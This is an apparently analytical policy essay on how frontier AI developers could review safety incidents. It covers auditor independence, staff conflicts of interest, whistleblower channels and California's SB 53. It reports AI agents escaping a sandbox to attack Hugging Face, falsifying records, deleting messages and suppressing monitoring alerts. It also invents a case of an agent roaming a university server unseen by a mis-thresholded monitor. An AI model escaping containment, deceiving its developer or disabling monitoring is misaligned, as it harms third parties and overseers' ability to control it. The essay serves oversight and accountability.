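Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that internal auditors report directly to the board so that executives don't control them. He points out that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training, and may play down worrying results, consciously or not. Internal auditors would oversee discussions of those results and challenge biased interpretations. They would also tell the directors how far to trust the company's risk reports. Non-executive directors need this because they work part-time and get most of their information from executives.

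Under this arrangement, safety staff would still explain the model and run the tests, but an auditor would judge their interpretation. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors' ability to spot bad practices. The studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other settings, but he found no study of its benefits and limitations at frontier AI developers.

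*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as what technical information auditors need and how often they should carry out audits. It leaves the question of how internal auditors, safety teams, outside evaluators and the board should divide the work to future research. A company that used this advice to set up an audit team would still have to decide what its safety staff could do in a review.

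Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance". They want outsiders to lead audits and define four levels of assurance that depend partly on how much those outsiders can learn from staff. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on formal statements by the company's employees. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence gathered over months. At the third, auditors can interview all relevant staff and have continuous access to internal communications about safety.

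According to the paper, the third level isn't feasible yet, technically or organisationally. But the interviews and access to messages depend more on a company's willingness than on new technology, so developers could offer them sooner. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from the proposal, but this doesn't weaken the argument that companies shouldn't assess themselves.

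Brundage and colleagues also suggest that if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, people who recently left a developer could take on narrow technical tasks in an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company, and everyone else involved should disclose theirs. Incident reviews could use current staff similarly, for specific tasks that need their knowledge, while someone else draws the conclusions.

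Schuett and Brundage's group disagree less than they seem to, because they want to inform different people. Schuett mainly wants directors to get accurate information, and internal auditors can provide it if the board protects them. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have good reason to believe the result. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive pressured an internal auditor, so even an excellent internal review may not persuade them.

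### Five grounds for keeping someone out

A developer can have five legitimate reasons to limit someone's part in a review. None of them justifies refusing to hear the person as a witness. A reasonable division of the six roles would be:

| Ground | Roles it rules out | Roles it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The person built or ran what failed | Decision-maker; contact for outsiders on questions about that work | Witness; technical investigator under someone else's direction; reviewer of the draft for factual errors; owner of the fixes, if another team checks them |
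| The person's conduct is in question | Technical investigator; contact for outsiders; decision-maker; owner of the fixes until the company settles the matter | Witness; reviewer of passages about their own conduct |
| Legal privilege | Reviewer of, or decision-maker on, the lawyers' confidential advice | All six roles in a separate factual review |
| Trade secrets | Any role that would require giving the person a secret they don't need; contact for outsiders on those files | Witness; the other roles, with access to fewer files |
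| The systems may be compromised | Any role that depends on the affected accounts or machines, until they are safe | All six roles, on clean equipment |

The first ground for exclusion is the easiest to apply too broadly. Safety staff work on so many parts of a model that a hostile manager could use it to disqualify nearly everyone who understands the incident. The NTSB avoids this by excluding people who were directly involved in an accident but accepting their expert colleagues. The rule should also apply to managers. If a company keeps the monitor's author away from the conclusions, it should not let the executive who approved the test edit them, because the executive also has a conflict of interest and has more power.

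A wider exclusion is justified when a staff member's own conduct is in question. Someone suspected of deleting logs, for example, shouldn't handle the remaining ones. But reviewers still need to hear from that person, who may be the only one able to explain the deletion and who deserves a chance to answer the accusation.

This ground for exclusion is also the most dangerous if a manager wants to silence a critic. The manager could open an inquiry into a researcher's conduct to remove her from a review just as she was about to report something damaging. To make that harder, somebody she has not criticised should decide whether the allegation is serious enough to exclude her. The evidence she has already collected should stay in the review once a colleague has checked it. Korbak's case is different, because OpenAI dismissed him more than a month after METR and Redwood published their report.

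Legal privilege is a reason for lawyers to keep their advice within a small group, but not a reason to stop engineers from establishing the facts. A company can misuse privilege by sending every interview through its lawyers and telling staff not to write anything down. A factual review kept separate from the legal work would avoid this.

Trade secrets rarely justify excluding safety staff altogether, because many of them already know the secrets. Where they don't, a developer could use a "clean team", a practice from company mergers that Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors. The team reads the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict. For example, two people could examine a secret training method and tell the other reviewers only whether it had rewarded the model for escaping.

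A company could abuse secrecy claims to withhold embarrassing records. An email objecting to a test rarely reveals how to build a model, and if one sentence does, the company can remove that sentence. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company's claim, as financial auditing standards allow. This would put more pressure on a developer than Apollo's right to tell readers that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

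After an incident like OpenAI's, in which agents gained administrator permissions on the company's own machines, the agents might be able to read the reviewers' messages or alter their evidence. It makes sense to start with a small group on clean laptops, and to avoid using the implicated model to summarise the transcripts. These precautions concern equipment, so the company should bring in other staff as soon as it has safe machines for them. Otherwise, a manager could keep an inconvenient expert out indefinitely by never declaring the emergency over.

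### An invented example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair software inside a test network that is meant to be sealed. The safety team designed the test and overlooked an open connection. The agent finds it and spends six hours exploring a university's server. The safety team also built the monitor that should have caught this, but it raises no alarm. The company finds out when the university complains.

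A sensible review would divide the roles as follows:

| Group | Roles | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who designed the test | Witnesses; owners of the fix to the network | Another team checks the fix |
| Safety staff who built the monitor | Witnesses; technical investigators when the monitor is rerun | A researcher from another department directs the work |
| Safety staff who did neither | Technical investigators; contact for an outside assessor | They do not judge their teammates' decisions |
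| Security engineers | Technical investigators, who copy the logs and trace the connection | Anyone who approved the network is only a witness on that point |
| Head of internal audit | Decision-maker on the scope and findings | Needs a technical adviser from outside the safety team |
| Lawyers | Advisers on what to tell the university and regulators | No control over the technical findings |
| Chief executive | Decision-maker on money and staff for the fixes | May comment on the findings but not change them |
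| Outside assessor | Reviewer of the draft and the evidence behind it | Sees who was kept out and why |

The monitor may have raised no alarm for at least three reasons. It may never have received the transcript, it may have classified the agent's behaviour as harmless, or it may have detected the danger but rated it too low to trigger an alarm. Before anyone reruns the monitor, the reviewers write down what result they would expect under each explanation. Brundage and colleagues recommend committing to predictions in advance because it prevents people from choosing an interpretation after seeing the result. It also lets the monitor's builders take part without giving them much room to explain away a bad outcome.

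The records show that the monitor did receive the transcript. When the investigators rerun the monitor on it, the transcript gets a danger score of 74 out of 100, below the alarm threshold of 80. They also discover that the safety team raised the threshold from 70 in March because false alarms were taking up too much of its time.

The monitor therefore detected the danger, but the new threshold stopped it from raising an alert. The monitor's builders may argue, perhaps rightly, that 80 was a reasonable choice given what they knew in March. But the head of internal audit should decide whether it was, after asking how many other transcripts had scored between 70 and 80 and whether anyone had checked them.

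### What changes if an executive overruled the team

Suppose instead that in March the safety team had asked to keep the threshold at 70, and the head of research had overruled it because false alarms were delaying tests.

The head of research becomes a witness whose decision is under review. He can't choose the reviewers, set the scope, redact the report or decide who should be kept out. Anyone who works for him faces an intimidation threat, so they shouldn't judge his decision either. The head of internal audit can still lead the review if she answers to the board. A company without such a person would need an outside investigator. If the chief executive supported the decision in March, he should take no part in the findings either, and should leave the response to the board.

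The change only partly improves the safety team's position. Its members no longer have to defend the threshold, but they did design a test with an open connection. They also have a new motive to focus the report on the head of research, since that would draw attention away from their own mistake. They should remain witnesses, and the reviewers should interview them separately, with no managers present. A security engineer who doesn't work for the head of research should copy the messages from March before either side knows the results of the rerun.

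The monitor scored the transcript 74, which would have triggered an alarm under the setting the team wanted, so the executive's decision helps explain why there was no alarm. If the score had been 60, neither setting would have caught the agent, so the executive's decision would not have caused this failure, though the board might still want to know how the company decides such questions. In either case, a fair report would say that the safety team left the connection open.

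### Would the safeguards hold?

The version with the executive is a good test of four safeguards, because a powerful person now has something to hide.

The head of research might try to exclude the whole safety team from a review on the grounds that it designed the test. If the company requires written reasons, he has to state his reason, which roles it rules out, who made the decision and when someone will reconsider it. Readers of the note can see that he made the decision himself and that he also has a conflict of interest. The requirement would achieve little if he could write only that he had lost trust in the team, or if nobody outside his department read the note.

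Korbak's complaint that OpenAI put nothing in writing shows why a written explanation matters. Wang warned that colleagues could be next "without being told why", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI said in a statement in Financial Express that it acted after "a thorough investigation". Dismissal is a much bigger step than exclusion from a review, but in both cases a written reason gives directors something to check. A company worried about secrets or lawsuits could keep the reason short and give the details only to the board.

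The right to comment on the draft protects against a report that is accurate but misleading. The draft in this example might say that the monitor "performed as configured". The safety team could point out that this is true but omits who configured the monitor and who objected. People barred from other roles in the review therefore need to see at least the passages about their own work.

Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and respond to an auditor's preliminary conclusions at defined points. The auditor would document the responses and include them in the final record where appropriate. This discourages private lobbying, because readers can see what the company wanted to change. But the paper gives this right to the company, and the head of research could write the company's response. An incident review would therefore have to give individual employees the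 same right.

A recorded dissent helps when people agree on the facts but not on how to interpret them. The safety team might accept the report's account of March but reject its conclusion that a threshold of 80 was reasonable. The dissent has to go to everyone who receives the report, as happened when Anthropic published its Stress-Testing Team's criticisms alongside its sabotage report. Otherwise the head of research could keep the dissent on file and send the board a report that looked unanimous.

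A dissent can be self-serving. For example, the people who built the monitor might use one to insist that nobody could have predicted the failure. A dissent should therefore state what part its signers played in the events. The lead reviewer should respond to it in the report, because a reader who sees only two opposing opinions may not know which one fits the evidence.

The direct line to the board is the most important safeguard, because the head of research could obstruct any of the others. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises the head of internal audit to tell the board if a senior manager has violated the organisation's ethical expectations, and to tell the entire board if the concern involves its chairman. A developer could similarly let safety staff take objections about a review to the board, without requiring them to prove misconduct first.

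Staff also need to be able to use that route privately. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators looking into Sam Altman after his brief removal in 2023. Altman was already back as chief executive, so staff who wanted to criticise him would have had good reason to hesitate.

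Directors may also need technical help. A director who doesn't know how monitors work could easily accept the claim that this one had "performed as configured". The internal auditors Schuett proposes could explain what was missing, or the board could hire its own adviser. But if the directors themselves had pressed the head of research to speed up testing, they would be judging the results of their own instructions, and an outsider should lead the review.

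## Where can staff turn if a review is blocked, narrowed or misreported?

Suppose the head of research in the invented example tells the board in a report that the monitor "performed as configured", and deletes the safety team's comment that he had raised the alarm threshold against its advice. An engineer on that team could complain inside the company or go to someone outside it. The table shows her options at OpenAI, which has published more detailed rules than its competitors. The first four rows follow OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026.

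| Step | Who receives the concern | Can she stay anonymous? | What reply is she owed? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Her manager, who is expected to escalate it promptly | No | None stated | The manager may work for the executive she is criticising |
| Safety committee | The Safety Advisory Group, if Compliance refers the matter | Only if Compliance withholds her name | None stated | The group's members work for the company's executives |
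| Anonymous hotline | The Compliance team | Yes | Notice that the review has ended; for misconduct, also an acknowledgement and an update | The details may identify her |
| Board | The Safety and Security Committee or the Audit Committee, if the matter reaches them | Only if Compliance withholds her name | None stated | Compliance may decide not to refer it |
| Regulator | For example, the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general | Yes, at the AI Office | From the AI Office, feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases | The complaint may fall outside the regulator's powers |
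| Legislator | A member of Congress or their staff | If the office agrees | None | The company may not answer the legislator's questions |
| Press | A journalist | If the journalist agrees | None | The company may dismiss her for a leak |

She doesn't have to take these steps in order. OpenAI says staff are free to report to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. It does not count journalists as an outside authority, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Only the policy's appendix for the European Union mentions legal protection for going public, which applies in limited cases, such as when an earlier report didn't lead to timely action, the public faces imminent danger, or someone might destroy the evidence.

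### Does a flawed review count as a reportable concern?

OpenAI handles misconduct complaints and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes breaches of law, regulation or company policy. An investigator first checks for conflicts of interest, then gathers documents, interviews the people involved and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could cause harm. Compliance and relevant experts consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

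Neither list of examples includes a flawed incident review, so the response would depend on how the engineer words her complaint. If she says the directors never learned who raised the threshold, she is reporting that decision-makers lacked information, which Compliance is supposed to check. If she says the review should have covered more ground, Compliance could reply that the company's leaders had discussed and settled the scope. If she can show that someone destroyed messages under a legal hold (an order to preserve records), she can report misconduct and should get a formal investigation.

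How soon an employee hears back from OpenAI depends on whether she reports misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, so an engineer who raises a concern about a misleading report might not hear back until after the board has acted on it.

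OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, lets Compliance ask a staff member follow-up questions without learning who she is. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify her. But if she reports an argument over a threshold that only six people knew about, the head of research could probably guess who she is.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024 to support people who raise concerns about AI companies, reviewed the new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The review found that the policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the old version, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. Some gaps remain, including the lack of an appeal or a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The policy also doesn't make clear how independent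 Compliance is from lawyers, HR and executives, or whether an employee could enforce its promises in court.

### What the other companies publish

Anthropic has published its rules for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not its policies on other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

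An engineer would find it difficult to report a narrow incident review under Anthropic's published rules, because the scaling policy doesn't cover how to investigate incidents. They could more easily report that a Risk Report misrepresented an incident, since the policy does govern those reports. AIWI thinks the reporting channel may also be open to outside research partners and evaluation organisations, but wanted Anthropic to clarify this.

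Google DeepMind has no public whistleblower policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access, though Meta has published its harassment policy and runs an integrity line.

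Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks, covering breaches of its safety framework and serious dangers to the public. Staff could report anonymously, and every report would go to the company's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. These recipients would understand the concerns, but an engineer with a complaint about the Chief AI Officer would need another route, and Meta's description to the institute doesn't include one.

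xAI told the institute in 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It has said that employees are protected if they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A misleading incident report would rarely meet that description, because the incident is usually over by then.

### How the policies rate

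AIWI checks only whether a company's policy and its results are public. The Future of Life Institute scores the quality of each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gives zero where it has no information. One of those points, which is close to the problem of a misreported review, covers whether a company protects staff who report that it deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed safety results.

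| Company | AIWI: is the policy public? | Institute: overall score, late 2025 | Institute: overall score, July 2026 | Institute: deception and suppressed results, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 5.6 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 | 10 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The AIWI column comes from AIWI's *AI Companies*, which gives Anthropic no credit for publishing part of its rules. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). No company reaches AIWI's next level, which requires publishing evidence of how well the system works, such as how many reports it receives and how many people leave after making one. Anthropic has come closest by promising to monitor compliance with its policy and have it reviewed internally and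 externally, but AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

OpenAI therefore has the most open policy but only the third-highest score for quality. The differences between the top three are too small to mean much, especially since two of OpenAI's marks look wrong. The institute gave it zero for anonymous two-way reporting, though the policy offers this, and full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, though the policy doesn't describe one and AIWI could not find one. OpenAI may have described one in its survey answers to the institute. If not, the two mistakes roughly cancel out in the average.

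The high marks for Google and Meta also call for caution, because they are based partly on what the companies told the institute. An engineer at Google DeepMind who wants to know whether she can safely report a misleading review would do better to read the internal policy than to rely on the score.

No company scored any points for watching for retaliation throughout the year after a case closes, or for having an outsider certify its system. Only Google scored for appeals, with half marks. An employee whose complaint fails therefore has little recourse inside any of these companies, and slow retaliation through pay or promotion may go unnoticed.

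The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its scores do not reflect the Hugging Face attack or the dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers. The scores also describe policies rather than conduct. For example, Meta's score more than doubled while Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director there, was still barred by an arbitration ruling from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces fines of $50,000 for each breach.

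In AIWI's interviews, many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's channels. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people took part or how it found them, so their views may not be typical.

### What changed in 2024

Much of the pressure for better channels dates from 2024. That May, OpenAI faced criticism over agreements that barred departing employees from disparaging the company and put their equity at risk. According to AIWI, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from future contracts and released former staff from existing ones, except where the terms bound both sides. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

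In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had kept staff from warning regulators about AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns that October. Its current policy says staff may go to regulators, though OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

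Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had written a memo about the company's security and shared it with board members. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports his claim that the company told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned. He also says that before his dismissal the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. No published rule can be traced to his case, and OpenAI's policy still doesn't tell staff how to contact a director directly.

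In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The letter did not prompt OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, which had opened two months earlier. The hotline only partly meets the letter's demand, because it leads to Compliance. The letter's main effect was to give campaigners a demand they still use. AIWI quotes it in a campaign for companies to publish their policies, which began in July 2025 and has gained more than 35 signatories.

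### Help from outside the company

Without going through their company, staff can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its whistleblower channel opened in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can use it. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving a name. People without a professional connection must use a separate complaints form, which is not anonymous, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

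eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadline as three months, or six in exceptional cases. It also reports that EU protection against retaliation has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Before then, people who used the tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

Whether the AI Office could act on a flawed review depends on what the company did with it. Providers' duties under the Act include incident reporting and cybersecurity, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. An engineer could plausibly report a violation if the company used a misleading review to tell the authorities that a serious incident was minor, but probably not if the review was merely shallow and stayed inside the company.

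Some employees can also speak to an embedded assessor. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team, but an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's list would need the company's permission first.

AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even internally. A company lawyer who receives a complaint must act in the company's interest and has no duty to tell the government. In support of its advice, AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first raised the matter internally, but that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so.

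Those figures suggest that an internal complaint isn't a safe first step, so it makes sense to get advice before revealing one's name. They don't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going straight to a regulator, since employers have a harder time identifying and punishing people who do so in secret. The figures also cover financial wrongdoing rather than AI safety.

AIWI's Contact Hub puts people in touch with specialist non-profits and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants provide financial support. Psst.org, a non-profit whose co-founder reviewed AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's first policy, also supports whistleblowers in the technology industry.

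AIWI's Third Opinion service may be more useful for someone who isn't sure anything is wrong. It lets an insider question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The engineer could ask whether a competent reviewer would normally mention that someone had raised an alarm threshold shortly before the alarm failed. She wouldn't need to name the company, the model or the score.

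An expert could tell her whether the omission was serious or common practice. But the expert would have only her description, so could not say whether the threshold had caused the failure. It can also be hard to ask a useful technical question without revealing something secret, so she should probably have a lawyer check the wording first.

### Is open debate inside the company enough?

Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, thinks recent events at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies to police themselves. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after signing the White House Accord, in which it promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. One of the three had been the contact for such an evaluation. The article argues that under a voluntary system a company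 shares only what it wants and hides the rest, so the public depends on insiders who can lose their jobs for talking.

The article also reports that OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The article cites a complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about further incidents when they asked.

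Koch's argument about the dismissals assumes that OpenAI punished the researchers for sharing information with evaluators, which the company denies. His argument about disclosure doesn't depend on that assumption. If outsiders keep finding incidents before the company announces them, staff who knew earlier either had no safe way to tell anyone or chose not to. Koch runs an organisation that helps whistleblowers, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check when outsiders found each incident and when the company announced it.

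OpenAI's answer is that staff already speak freely. In the note reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that debates about safety happen every day at the company, are "often spirited and highly critical", and are essential to making the right decisions. The policy on raising concerns similarly asks managers to listen, and says that most safety questions are best discussed during normal work because they need so much context.

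The dismissed researchers largely agree with OpenAI's claim about its culture while they worked there. They wrote that they could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to draw on outside experts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They now fear that their former colleagues no longer know where they stand. OpenAI's claim and the researchers' complaint may both be accurate if the company tolerates argument among colleagues but is much less tolerant when it thinks someone has taken information outside the company.

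Open debate helps most before a decision. It helps much less when everyone has heard an engineer's objection and the head of research then deletes it from the report. She needs to reach someone who can overrule him. OpenAI has agreed that Transluce, one of its outside assessors, may take an unresolved dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI's published policy does not give employees that right.

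## Which staff does the law protect, and what does it leave out?

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state, and it forbids them to punish some employees for warning the authorities. The engineer whose comment the head of research deleted might therefore have legal protection if she told California's attorney general, but the law would not require the developer to restore her comment to the report.

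### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since, but outsiders can't always tell how much computing power a company has used.

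The law gives special protection to a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition lists no job titles. It could be read narrowly to cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, or broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, because one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, but that a court may have to decide.

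An engineer who builds monitors has a strong claim to protection under either reading, but a product manager who happened to see the same evidence probably doesn't. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who had wanted broad, standard provisions and complained that legislators had "winnowed" them down to certain people and certain threats.

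### What the employee must believe

To be protected, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. She can meet this standard even if her belief turns out to be wrong.

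The danger test is hard to meet. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to qualify, and worries that people will keep quiet because they can't calculate the harm.

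The other test, whether the company broke the transparency rules, is more useful for someone who objects to an incident review. A company breaks these rules if it fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A large developer also breaks the rules if it doesn't follow its own published framework.

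The law also limits who can receive a protected disclosure. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) lists the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and on what they have done in response. They must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

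OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for answering AI safety concerns, but the law entitles some of its staff to a monthly update if their concern meets the legal test. Quarterly reports to the directors also make it harder for an executive to suppress a complaint. But the law doesn't require an independent investigation.

LawAI found that the law sets a lower standard for using the anonymous channel than for protection from retaliation. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her concern qualifies, but protection requires reasonable cause. An employee who properly reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under this section if a manager worked out who she was and the company punished her.

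If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Suppose it dismisses a researcher two weeks after she writes to the attorney general, citing her use of a messaging app. She has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

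She can also ask for a temporary injunction while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant one, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay reasonable lawyers' fees.

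California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for breaking its whistleblower rules, while a large developer can pay up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. LawAI doubts that a $10,000 fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A private lawsuit is a greater threat, especially if the company has to explain a dismissal in court.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

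Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office, which receives the reports, later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophe of the kind described above, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The attack caused nothing on that scale. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

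Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the attack met each part of that definition. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July the public couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to establish, because nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and this attack was far from causing mass injury.

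The evaluation exception is more disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interpreted the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive the company and attack a real one. Their reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", not everything that happens during an evaluation.

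Evidence published since July strengthens the case for deception, because METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified some of their records and tried to delete messages. It is weaker evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe. A later disclosure may come closer to meeting the definition. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this during ordinary work, the evaluation exception wouldn't apply, but the state would still have to prove deception and increased risk.

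The threshold also affects staff. Before the August hearing, a researcher could reasonably have believed that OpenAI had to report the attack. Now that a state official has said otherwise, she would find it harder to claim reasonable cause if her company did not report a similar attack.

Even when a company must report an incident, it has to disclose little. The state's form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A company could complete it accurately without mentioning that an executive had raised an alarm threshold against advice.

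OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass an outside company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would bring attacks like the one on Hugging Face closer to being covered by the law. The requested changes concern models and security, not staff protections.

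### Three people with the same evidence

Whether California law protects someone who knows that a review left out evidence depends heavily on their job and on whom they tell.

| Who speaks, and to whom | SB 53's staff protection | California's general whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the evidence shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it shows a breach of any law |
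| A safety researcher tells a private evaluator | No | No |
| A contractor tells the attorney general | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | No, with the same exception |
| A contractor tells a private evaluator | No | No |

The researcher who goes to the attorney general has chosen the right recipient, but the law may not protect what she reports. SB 53 doesn't require an incident review to be complete, so an omission isn't in itself a breach. The incident in the invented example, in which an agent spent six hours on a university's server, is also unlikely to amount to a catastrophic danger. She would have a stronger case if she could show that the company misled someone. For example, if it told the public that its monitors had worked as intended while it knew about the altered threshold, she could reasonably believe that it had made a misleading statement about how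 it manages catastrophic risk.

Her case is weaker if the report went only to the board. The ban on misleading statements doesn't specify an audience, but a court might doubt that a company can break it by misleading its own directors. She might instead argue that the company ignored its published framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. This is difficult to argue when the framework is vague. For example, OpenAI's procedure calls for a retrospective only "if needed", so leaving one out would rarely be a breach.

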